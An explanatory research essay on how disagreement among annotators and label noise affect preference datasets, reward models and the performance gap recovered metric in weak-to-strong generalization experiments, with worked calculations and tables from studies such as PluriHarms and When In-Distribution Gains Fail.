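Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided the problem of different prompts by using one translated set of 60 everyday prompts to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For many prompts, the replies included one that leaned towards traditional or religious values, one towards secular values, and one in between. Preferences varied widely within all five countries, so an annotator's nationality would be a poor guide to their choices. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle of this range. Random choices would too, with some spread, so some of the variation may not come from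 values.

The same study suggests that ordinary preference data understate disagreement. A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that appeals to faith or a secular one. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, an average of only about 15% of the sets across 21 models included a reply that leaned traditional. If both replies in a pair are secular, a religious annotator and an atheist may well choose the same one, and the dataset then records agreement.

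In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Sap and colleagues' first study found strong correlations, but it averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts and asked about attitudes directly relevant to those posts. Background seems to matter a good deal when an item touches on it, but much less across a broad mix of items.

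### Did the annotators have a preference to record?

Most of this research assumes that annotators' choices reflect their preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues question this. They argue that RLHF relies on three assumptions: that a person has a preference between the replies, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's answers recovers the signal. Pluralists, who want AI systems to reflect a range of human values, usually dispute only the third. But combining answers more fairly does not help if some of them express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether responses are valid before deciding how to aggregate them.

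The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues had little connection with their earlier ones. Many apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Later work in psychology showed that people often construct a preference when asked for one. For instance, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of AI replies are easier than this, particularly when one reply is clearly better. They expect the problem to be worst on unfamiliar and value-laden questions.

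To test this, they looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the median participant, the share was 56%. The team examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

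The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent, not 57% of all ratings. They call an unstable rating a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and a constructed preference when it offers several plausible bases. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows almost directly from that definition.

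The PluriHarms results are more worrying because they concern harm. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing.

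The less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise that averages out. Some of this gap in ratings may exist because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter might remove people with a more permissive view of harm along with people who have no view. The paper leaves open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

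*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) takes the pluralist position and starts from the opposite assumption, that every annotator has a definite preference between any two replies. On this view, if 60% of annotators prefer reply A, the percentage should be kept, because recording only a win for A discards the minority's view. The paper doesn't sort annotators into demographic groups, partly because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

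The percentage of annotators who disagree can't by itself show whether the cause is error or a difference of values. If 100 annotators split evenly between two replies, the data would look the same whether 50 firmly preferred each reply or all 100 chose at random. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking everyone again, since people with firm views would repeat their choices and people choosing at random would do so only half the time. Most preference datasets don't include repeat judgments from the same annotators.

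Repeating a question also has limits as a test for error. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if the researchers meant something else. And a person who chooses A three times out of four may simply have a weak preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues agree can be reasonable to train on. They also accept that stable disagreements call for pluralist methods. How much of the disagreement is stable remains in dispute. In PRISM, about 80% of the repeated ratings stayed within 15 points.

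### Majority votes and agreement on severe harm

Ordinary practice arguably handles most disagreement between annotators. Annotators had no serious disagreement on 61% of the pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2. Voting works well when a correct answer exists and annotators make mistakes independently. If each of five annotators is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and adding annotators improves the label further.

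When annotators disagree because they want different things, adding votes makes the label more predictable but doesn't show that anyone in the minority made a mistake. If 60% of a population prefers A and 40% prefers B, the majority of five randomly chosen people will favour A about 68% of the time, and the majority of the whole population always will.

Reward models trained on combined labels then score replies almost the same way when annotators are sharply divided as when they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better reply, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the combined one did not fix the problem.

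Another argument for a single gold label is that people agree about the worst things. Halpern and colleagues allow that people may share an intuition about safety, even if they don't about other aims. PluriHarms offers some support for this argument. Li and colleagues had a language model write prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to unmistakably harmful. People's ratings varied most from level 0.4 to level 0.8 and less near the ends.

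There is little evidence on the most severe prompts, however. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to take only 3% of their 150 prompts, or four or five, from the two highest levels. The scale also stops at 100, so anything that most people find terrible gets similar ratings. Their instructions gave a question about trafficking children as the example of a 100. The reactor prompts show that a person can recognise a severe danger in one technical phrasing and miss it in another, although that looks more like a failure to understand than a difference of values. DICES could provide a better test, because each of its conversations has over 100 ratings and its researchers also labelled each one as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

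Annotators who strongly agree that a request is harmful may still disagree on preference labels, which compare replies. One prompt in MultiPref is a question about why Latinos are privileged. Both replies challenge the premise, one by saying that all people can experience privilege and oppression, the other with an apology and a flat correction. In MultiPref, 20% of the disputed examples involved a choice between two kinds of refusal, while 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing.

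## What does the performance gap recovered mean when the gold labels are noisy or one-sided?

Random annotator mistakes in the gold labels don't change the performance gap recovered (PGR), but they make it harder to measure. If the labels reflect values that one population holds and another doesn't, a student's PGR can rise even as the student agrees less with the other population's labels.

### Random errors in the test labels

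Take a task with two possible answers, one of them true. Suppose each gold label in the test set is wrong with probability e, whatever the item is about and whatever the models predict. A model scores a point if it and the label are both right, or both wrong:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy)

= e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

If a fraction e of the binary gold labels is flipped at random, a model's measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e) times its true accuracy, apart from sampling error. PGR is the ratio of two differences in accuracy. The added e cancels in each difference, leaving 1 − 2e times the true difference, and that factor cancels in the ratio. For any three fixed models, PGR is therefore the same as with perfect gold labels, apart from sampling error, as long as e is below 0.5.

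For example, if the supervisor, student and ceiling are truly right on 70%, 80% and 90% of the items, the PGR is 0.5. With e = 0.25, their measured accuracies are 60%, 65% and 70%, and the PGR is still 0.5.

An error rate of 25% is plausible for preference labels. If two people each choose wrongly a quarter of the time, independently of each other, they are both right or both wrong 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers. If all of that disagreement were random error, equally common among workers and researchers, even a perfect model would score only 75% against the workers' labels. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

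Noise in the gold labels makes PGR less precise. In the example, the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 10, but the sampling error does not shrink. On 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1000), or about 1.5 points. An error of that size in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.15. With perfect labels, the standard error would be 1.3 points on a gap of 20, which moves the PGR by only 0.06. The experimenters would need nearly six times as many test items to match that precision with noisy labels.

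The cancellation also depends on the label errors being unrelated to the items. Suppose half of the test items are easy and have perfect labels, while the other half are hard and have random labels, each equally likely to be right or wrong. The supervisor is right on 80% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, the student on 100% and 60%, and the ceiling on 100% and 80%. Their true accuracies are again 70%, 80% and 90%. But every model scores 50% against random labels, so the measured accuracies are 65%, 75% and 75%, and the PGR is 1. The student seems to have closed the whole gap because the ceiling's remaining advantage is entirely on items with random labels. If the student had made its gains on the hard items instead, the PGR would have been 0.

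Errors in preference data seem to cluster in this way. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better. The paper attributes this to inconsistent annotation. It also says that traditional methods for noisy labels suit preference data poorly, because they usually assume that errors don't depend on the item.

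### Why did students recover so little on ChatGPT's preference labels?

Random errors in the test labels can't explain why plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap on OpenAI's preference data. If the students had truly recovered half of the gap, random flips would have left the PGR near one half. Errors that cluster on certain items could have lowered the PGR, but they could also have raised it.

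Reward models tolerate a lot of noise in their training labels, so this noise is probably not a better explanation, even though it affects what the models learn. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped training labels at random and found that performance hardly changed until 30 to 40% of them were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random noise in 25% of the training labels lowered the average score on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804.

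The formula for test noise helps to explain this tolerance. If annotators would choose reply A with probability p when they make no slips, noisy labels favour A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. A p of 0.9 becomes 0.7 when e is 0.25. A reward model that learns the noisy probability is less confident, but it still scores A higher, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* observed this loss of confidence, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped. Models trained on HH-RLHF were already rather uncertain before noise was added, which the paper takes as a possible sign that the dataset's labels are noisier to begin with.

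Those experiments trained reward models directly on gold labels, so they don't show how noise affects a student that learns from a supervisor. Still, training noise could produce a PGR of 0.1 only if it hurt the student far more than the ceiling, but the student trains only on the predictions of a supervisor that has averaged over many of the annotators' errors. In preliminary trials without much tuning, Burns and colleagues also tried a training objective designed for noisy labels and, separately, added random noise to the weak labels. Neither improved the final results.

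There is evidence that the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On all three kinds of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. But early stopping on ground truth added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and only about 5 on preferences, so late overfitting explains little of the difference in PGR between the two. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors less, but their PGR on preferences stayed poor.

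A third possibility is that much of what the ceiling model learns about this task is specific to the labellers. Burns and colleagues found that on many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five examples with gold labels worked about as well as fine-tuning them on the whole training set. These models evidently had most of the relevant knowledge already, so it makes sense to treat the ceiling on those tasks as a measure of that knowledge. By contrast, if OpenAI told its labellers to mark down replies that hedge on settled questions but not on open ones, a large model could learn that rule from thousands of gold labels, whereas a student could learn it only as far as the supervisor's labels convey it.

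Suppose the ceiling leads the supervisor by 10 points, where 2 come from a better sense of what makes a reply good and 8 come from house rules. A student that recovers only the 2 points for quality gets a PGR of 0.2, even though it has learned as much about quality as the ceiling has. The rules would have to be too subtle for the supervisor to learn, since anything both models learn from gold labels is not part of the gap. Outsiders can't check how much of the gap comes from such rules without seeing OpenAI's instructions to its labellers.

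The last explanation is that the strong model represents what makes a reply good, but not prominently enough for weak labels to bring it out. Burns and colleagues call this a lack of salience. The gains from generative fine-tuning support the idea, since that method uses no preference labels. The ceiling model got the same extra training, so an unequal comparison doesn't explain the gains. Text alone presumably can't teach labeling conventions for choosing between replies. The evidence is imperfect, though, because humans or stronger models wrote some of the replies, and the student might have learned from their quality.

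On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured salience more directly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on gold labels. It reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probe reached 78%, so this step had made the gold answer easier to read from the activations, even though the weak labels were often wrong. A similar comparison on preference labels would help to separate low salience from house rules, because weak labels can't make rules more salient to a model that has never encountered them.

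EleutherAI, a research group, found consistent gains over the supervisor on 21 language datasets with open models, so the good results on language tasks don't depend on OpenAI's models. Results on other data suggest that preference tasks don't always have a low PGR. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, plain fine-tuning of a Llama student recovered 32% of the gap on HelpSteer3, 73% on UltraFeedback and 99% on the helpful half of HH-RLHF. These percentages are much higher than OpenAI's 10%, but the gaps were only 5.3, 2.4 and 3.2 points wide.

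### When the supervisor nearly matches the ceiling

The same study tested Qwen models, and some of the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were close to zero. On the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the Qwen supervisor agreed with 71.05% of the gold labels and the ceiling agreed with 71.31%. A student with plain fine-tuning reached 71.50%, a gain of 0.45 points on a gap of 0.26, so its PGR was 173%. Another student reached 73.80% with the paper's own method, ANCHOR, which penalises a student for moving its internal representations too far from those of the pretrained model. Its PGR was about 1,060%.

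The test set had 2,332 pairs of replies, so a gap of 0.26 points is about six pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor and ceiling were 0.08 points apart, or one pair out of 1,222. PGRs on that dataset ranged from about 1,000% for plain fine-tuning to 4,200% for SEAM, another of the four methods compared. On the helpful half of HH-RLHF, SEAM's PGR was about −1,300%, although its student was only 3.4 points less accurate than the supervisor.

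Each accuracy is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. For the 0.26-point gap, the standard deviation between runs was 0.65 points for the supervisor and 0.72 for the ceiling. Even after averaging over three runs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.56 points, roughly twice the gap.

With the plain student's accuracy unchanged, its PGR would have been 46% if the ceiling had come out one standard deviation higher, at 72.03%. If the ceiling had come out one standard deviation lower, at 70.59%, it would have been below the accuracy of the student's supervisor, and the PGR would have been −98% even though the student outscored both.

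*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* warns that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and reports it mainly for comparison with earlier work. The paper also gives the raw gain, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. The plain student's gain of 0.45 points is smaller than the variation between the supervisor's runs. ANCHOR's gain of 2.75 points is about four times that variation, so this student probably did outperform its supervisor, but the PGR of 1,060% is no further evidence of that.

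A student can score above the ceiling because the ceiling is just another trained model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, says that PGR "usually" lies between 0 and 1 and that the ceiling serves only as a reference. In the 12 combinations of model family and dataset in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, plain students beat the ceiling five times and ANCHOR students eight times.

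One likely reason is that weak labels are less extreme than gold ones. The gold label is 0 or 1 even when the worker hesitated over the pair, while the weak label might be 0.55. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that such soft labels improve reward models considerably. A model trained on hard labels can keep reducing its training error by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. With soft labels the error can't approach zero, and the paper argues that the model learns more robust features instead.

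The comparison with ANCHOR may also be unequal. The paper reports one ceiling for all four methods, so it measures students trained with and without the extra penalty against the same ceiling. A ceiling model trained on gold labels with the penalty might have scored higher too, as the ceiling did with generative fine-tuning at OpenAI.

None of this would make the student's values better than those of the people who labelled the data. The student agrees with Anthropic's workers 73.80% of the time, more often than a model trained on their own choices does, so it predicts their choices better. Tests against their labels can't show that a model judges replies better than the workers do, because any disagreement with a worker's choice is scored as an error.

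### Two populations and one score

Labels that consistently reflect one population's values have a different effect from random errors, which don't favour anyone's values. In a made-up example, populations A and B agree on 70% of the test items and give opposite labels on the other 30%, the contested items, and all the gold labels come from A. A model's accuracy by either population's labels then depends only on how often it is right on the agreed items and how often it gives A's label on the contested ones.

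accuracy by A's labels = 0.7 × accuracy on agreed items + 0.3 × share of A's labels on contested items

accuracy by B's labels = 0.7 × accuracy on agreed items + 0.3 × (1 − share of A's labels on contested items)

| Model | Right on agreed items | Gives A's label on contested items | Accuracy by A's labels | Accuracy by B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 50% | 0.49 + 0.15 = 64% | 0.49 + 0.15 = 64% |
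| Strong student | 80% | 80% | 0.56 + 0.24 = 80% | 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% |
| Strong ceiling, trained on A's labels | 90% | 90% | 0.63 + 0.27 = 90% | 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% |

The experimenters have only A's labels, so they report a PGR of (80 − 64) / (90 − 64) = 16 / 26, or 0.62. Of the student's 16-point gain, 56 − 49 = 7 points come from the agreed items. The other 24 − 15 = 9 points, more than half, come from giving A's label more often on the contested items. By B's labels, the student gains the same 7 points but loses 9, so it ends up 2 points below its supervisor.

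A student that favored neither population would have a lower PGR than the student in the table. If it matched the ceiling on the agreed items, with 90% right, and gave A's label on half of the contested ones, it would score 0.63 + 0.15 = 78% by either population's labels. Both populations would find it much better than the supervisor, and B would find it much better than the student in the table. Yet its PGR would be only 14 / 26, or 0.54, so researchers who choose between training methods by PGR would pick the one that favors A's labels.

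The standard design can't reveal the difference, because it uses the same population's labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling and score the test. It includes none of B's labels, and A's labels don't show which items B would have labelled differently. Even the student's exact accuracy by A's labels doesn't determine its accuracy by B's. A student that is right on 90% of the agreed items and gives A's label on 57% of the contested ones scores 80% by A's labels, the same as the student in the table, and so has the same PGR of 0.62. By B's labels it scores 76%, while the student in the table scores 62%.

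More data from A would not separate the two parts of the gain either. It would reduce the sampling error and give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. To separate the parts, someone has to get B's judgments on the test items too, or at least find out which items are contested.

Pooling annotators from both populations changes PGR but doesn't solve the problem. If a coin flip decides whether an A or a B worker labels each test item, every model scores 50% on the contested items, whichever labels it gives. For the three models in the table, PGR then falls to 0.5, the share of the gap that the student recovered on the agreed items. A's labels no longer influence PGR, but the test also no longer shows that the student gives A's label on 80% of the contested items. Dropping contested items, as ETHICS largely does, has the same effect.

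In real populations, two groups are more likely to differ by degrees than to give opposite answers every time. The smaller the differences, the less a student can gain by following one side. Still, assuming disagreement on 30% of items is moderate, given that annotators seriously disagreed on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

### Which errors does a student copy?

The supervisor in the example gives A's label on only half of the contested items, but its student does so on 80% of them. A large model might already favour A's labels after pretraining. It might also learn A's criterion from the agreed items, where the supervisor's labels are more reliable, and then apply it more consistently than the supervisor could. How much the student picks up a leaning in the labels depends on whether that leaning follows a pattern it can learn, and an experiment in an appendix of the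 OpenAI paper shows how large this effect can be.

Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels for each language dataset they tested, flipping just enough gold labels in each set to match a real weak supervisor's error rate. In one set they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or the items on which it was most confidently right. They then trained students on each set and compared them with students trained on the real supervisor's labels.

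Although the sets of labels were equally accurate, PGR varied enormously between them. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels often improved for a while and then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest prompts, and often kept improving to the end of training when the errors were random. Burns and colleagues point out that random errors make it easy to get a high PGR but are very unlike the errors human supervisors would make.

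Judged by B's labels, A's labels are 70% accurate, and their errors all follow a pattern. If the errors were random, the noise formula with e = 0.3 would apply, and the student in the table, which scores 62% by B's labels, would score 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.62, or about 55%, by A's. It actually scores 80% by A's labels, because it has learned what B would call A's errors.

Real preference labels presumably reflect both shared tastes and random errors. In another appendix experiment, Burns and colleagues took one of the supervisors that a student could copy perfectly on science questions and flipped some of its labels at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. If preference labels behave the same way, a student would lose the workers' random errors and keep their shared tastes, and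 would then represent the population more faithfully than most of the individual labels do.

Methods that try to correct for label noise can go wrong when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped some of Anthropic's preference labels, either at random or depending on the length of the replies. It then compared several training methods, including DPO and Dr.DPO, a variant that models label noise explicitly. When the flips depended on length and affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO did worse than DPO. Length was also the most common cause of disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If one population likes short replies and another likes long ones, a method built to remove random errors may do the most harm on the pairs where they differ.

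## Does success on one set of human judgments carry over to another?

If a student has mostly learned one population's tastes, it should do worse on labels from other people. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* offers a rough test of this by training models on one preference dataset and testing them on others that are supposed to measure the same quality.

The experiments used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness, including the two halves of HH-RLHF (HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless below). In the Llama experiments, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters labelled data for a student with 8 billion, and in the Qwen experiments the sizes were 1.7 and 8 billion. Each student learned from weak labels on one dataset, its home dataset. The researchers then tested it on that dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. Each training method therefore has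 12 results on home datasets and 24 on other datasets.

### Did students still beat their supervisors?

The study measures transfer in two ways. The *absolute out-of-distribution gain* is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on a dataset that neither trained on. The *net transfer score* is that gain minus any amount by which the student did worse than its supervisor on the dataset they trained on. SEAM, one of the methods compared, has the strong model write out reasons based on principles before the weak model picks a label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 10.0 points on HH-Helpful but did 15.7 points worse than it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.7.

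Both measures compare the student with a supervisor that is also being tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, which can make weak results look respectable. The Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 picked the preferred reply in HH-Helpful only 53.0% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%. Its student with plain fine-tuning got 54.4%, which counts as a gain of 1.5 points.

By this standard, plain fine-tuning rarely failed. Students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on datasets they weren't trained on, tied in one and lost one by 0.04 points. Their average gain was 2.4 points in these tests and 1.2 on the datasets they were trained on. The paper's title fits some of the other methods better. With the confidence loss, for instance, a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 1.2 points on that dataset but lost 0.4 on HH-Harmless.

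In the made-up example with populations A and B, the student outperformed its supervisor when scored on A's labels but did worse than its supervisor when scored on B's. The real students did not, on average, show this pattern. Much of what they gained evidently helped them predict more than one set of labels, though they also had more room to improve on sets other than their supervisors' own, because the supervisors did so badly on those.

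### Models trained on gold labels lose accuracy too

The larger losses have little to do with weak supervision. The tables below give the accuracy of the strong ceilings in per cent, with the Llama result first and the Qwen result second in each cell.

| Gold labels used for training | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
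| HH-Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Gold labels used for training | Tested on HH-Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

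Within a column, the test stays the same and only the training data change. A Llama model scores 72.6% on HH-Helpful when trained on that dataset's gold labels and 61.0% when trained on HelpSteer3's. This difference of nearly 12 points arises without any weak supervisor.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses these ceilings to split each student's shortfall into two parts. For a student that trained on dataset S and is tested on dataset T:

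total shortfall = accuracy of T's ceiling on T − accuracy of S's student on T

= (accuracy of T's ceiling on T − accuracy of S's ceiling on T)

+ (accuracy of S's ceiling on T − accuracy of S's student on T)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by learning from S's gold labels instead of T's. The second is the further accuracy lost by learning from weak labels on S instead of gold ones. The accuracy of S's ceiling cancels out when the brackets are added, so they always sum to the total shortfall. When the plain Llama student moved from HelpSteer3 to HH-Helpful, its shortfall was 72.6 − 54.4 = 18.2 points. The change of gold labels accounts for 11.7 points and weak supervision for 6.6, which sum to 18.3 because of rounding.

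That was an unusually bad case for weak supervision. Averaged over all 24 away tests, plain students fell 6.37 points short, of which 5.22 points came from the change of gold labels and 1.15 from weak supervision. About four fifths of the shortfall would have remained even if the supervisor's labels had been as good as the gold labels.

The average drop from changing gold labels is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is weak evidence that people agree more about harm, because it is low only when tests on PKU-SafeRLHF are included. Models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's labels 3 to 7 points better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor trained on RAIL scored 93.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 89.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset's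 own gold labels. Without the tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average drop for harmlessness is 5.9 points.

The study does not explain this oddity. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels mark the safer of two replies, so its test pairs may be easy for any model that has learned to recognize harm in general, while its training data might be noisier or teach something narrower. A difference in values between two populations can't be negative, so the first bracket measures something besides that difference, at least for this dataset.

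### What does anchoring repair?

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on a single dataset pulls the student away from broadly useful features it acquired in pretraining and towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model beside the student during training. For each reply, it compares the two models' internal activations in the last layer, token by token, and adds the difference to the training objective:

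loss = loss on the weak labels + λ × mean squared difference in activations

The number λ sets how strongly the student is tied to its starting point. The comparison covers the reply but not the prompt, and the frozen copy is not needed after training.

Anchoring reduces the average shortfall on sets of judgments not used for training from 6.37 to 5.45 points. The part due to weak supervision drops from 1.15 points to 0.23. The other 5.22 points, due to the change of gold labels, stay the same because they are the difference between two ceilings, the models trained on gold labels. The researchers did not anchor the ceilings, so it is unknown how much better they would have transferred with anchoring.

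HelpSteer3 and HH-Helpful illustrate both results. Anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy on HH-Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as the HelpSteer3 ceiling but more than 11 points below a model trained on HH-Helpful's own gold labels. Anchoring lowered the Qwen student's accuracy from 59.4%, which matched the small supervisor's, to 56.8%. Neither stronger anchoring nor anchoring the middle layers helped Qwen.

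Qwen's ceiling also had trouble with the same pair of datasets, beating the supervisor by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but scoring 1.0 point below it on HH-Helpful. The HH-Helpful test is the only one of the 24 away tests where a larger model trained on gold labels did worse than the small supervisor. That is what one would expect if learning one population's labels more thoroughly made a model agree less with another's, but a single one-point drop is weak evidence for this.

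A linear probe gives some idea of what anchoring preserves. The researchers froze Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted the probe to their activations using HelpSteer3's gold labels. Anchoring improved the probe's accuracy from 71.1% to 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and from 55.1% to 60.0% on HH-Helpful. The anchored activations hold more information about preferences, but a probe fitted on HelpSteer3 still gets 40% of the HH-Helpful pairs wrong.

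Anchoring also had some practical benefit, raising the rate at which Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback replies from 45.2% to 48.9%. Simpler restraints, such as stopping training early or limiting how far the model's weights could move, gave part of the improvement, and one of them transferred better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. The best λ was the smallest of the three the researchers tried, so even weaker anchoring might have worked better.

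### Different values or just different datasets?

The 5.22 points can't be attributed to differences in values alone, because moving from HelpSteer3 to HH-Helpful changes much more than the annotators. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred replies 389, compared with 162 and 56 in HH-Helpful. Different models wrote the replies. The labelling policies also differ, since HelpSteer3 combines graded judgments from several annotators and HH-Helpful records one worker's choice. The researchers say their experiment can't separate these causes.

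Among the helpfulness datasets, performance drops most when the gold labels change between HelpSteer3 and HH-Helpful, by roughly 12 to 14 points in either direction. The drop is between 2 and 10 points when they change to or from UltraFeedback. People labelled the first two datasets and GPT-4 rated the third, so the difference between human and machine judgments can't be the main source of the loss. Reply length fits the pattern better, because UltraFeedback's preferred replies average 275 tokens, which is between the averages for the other two. With only three datasets, many other explanations would fit too.

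The amount of training data doesn't explain much either. RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets, with fewer than 8,000 training pairs, but models trained on it transferred better than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has more than three times as many pairs.

Even *good* transfer is weak evidence of shared values, because a rule based only on length can also transfer well. The preferred reply is the longer one in 59% of HH-Helpful pairs and 56% of pairs in each of the other two helpfulness datasets, so always picking the longer reply would score slightly above chance on all three and transfer almost perfectly between them. If the test pairs resemble the rest of HH-Helpful, this rule would score about 59% there, above the Qwen ceiling from HelpSteer3 and only 2 points below the Llama ceiling. In the harmlessness datasets, the preferred reply is longer in just 34 to 43% of pairs, so a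 rule that favors shorter replies would transfer between those.

A cleaner experiment would collect labels for the same items from different groups of people, train one model on each group's labels, and test every model on every group's labels. No weak-to-strong experiment of this kind seems to have been published. The nearest studies train models directly on raters' judgments.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had five raters score the same 2,000 research ideas. Two were PhD-level researchers and three were language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The team trained five reward models from the same starting model, one on each rater's scores, and tested how often each reward model ranked a pair of ideas in the same order as a given rater.

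| Ratings used for training | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Replacing one researcher's ratings with the other's lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while replacing them with a language model's lowered scores by 9 to 34 points, in one case to below chance. The items were the same throughout, so differences in prompts or reply length can't explain the drops. Success on a language model's gold labels would have been a very poor guide to either researcher's judgments.

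Even this comparison changed more than the rater. The researchers gave each idea a single score for how much they liked it, whereas the language models scored it on seven scales, including novelty and feasibility. The reward models trained on the language models' scores also received a literature review that the other two did not. These differences may explain some of the gap between people and machines. Two people's taste in research ideas is also weak evidence of how populations differ on harm or ethics.

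Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied larger groups and a subject closer to harm. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a shared pool of 1,761 replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals. The team then fine-tuned seven language models on each group's ratings, using an equal number of ratings per group. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

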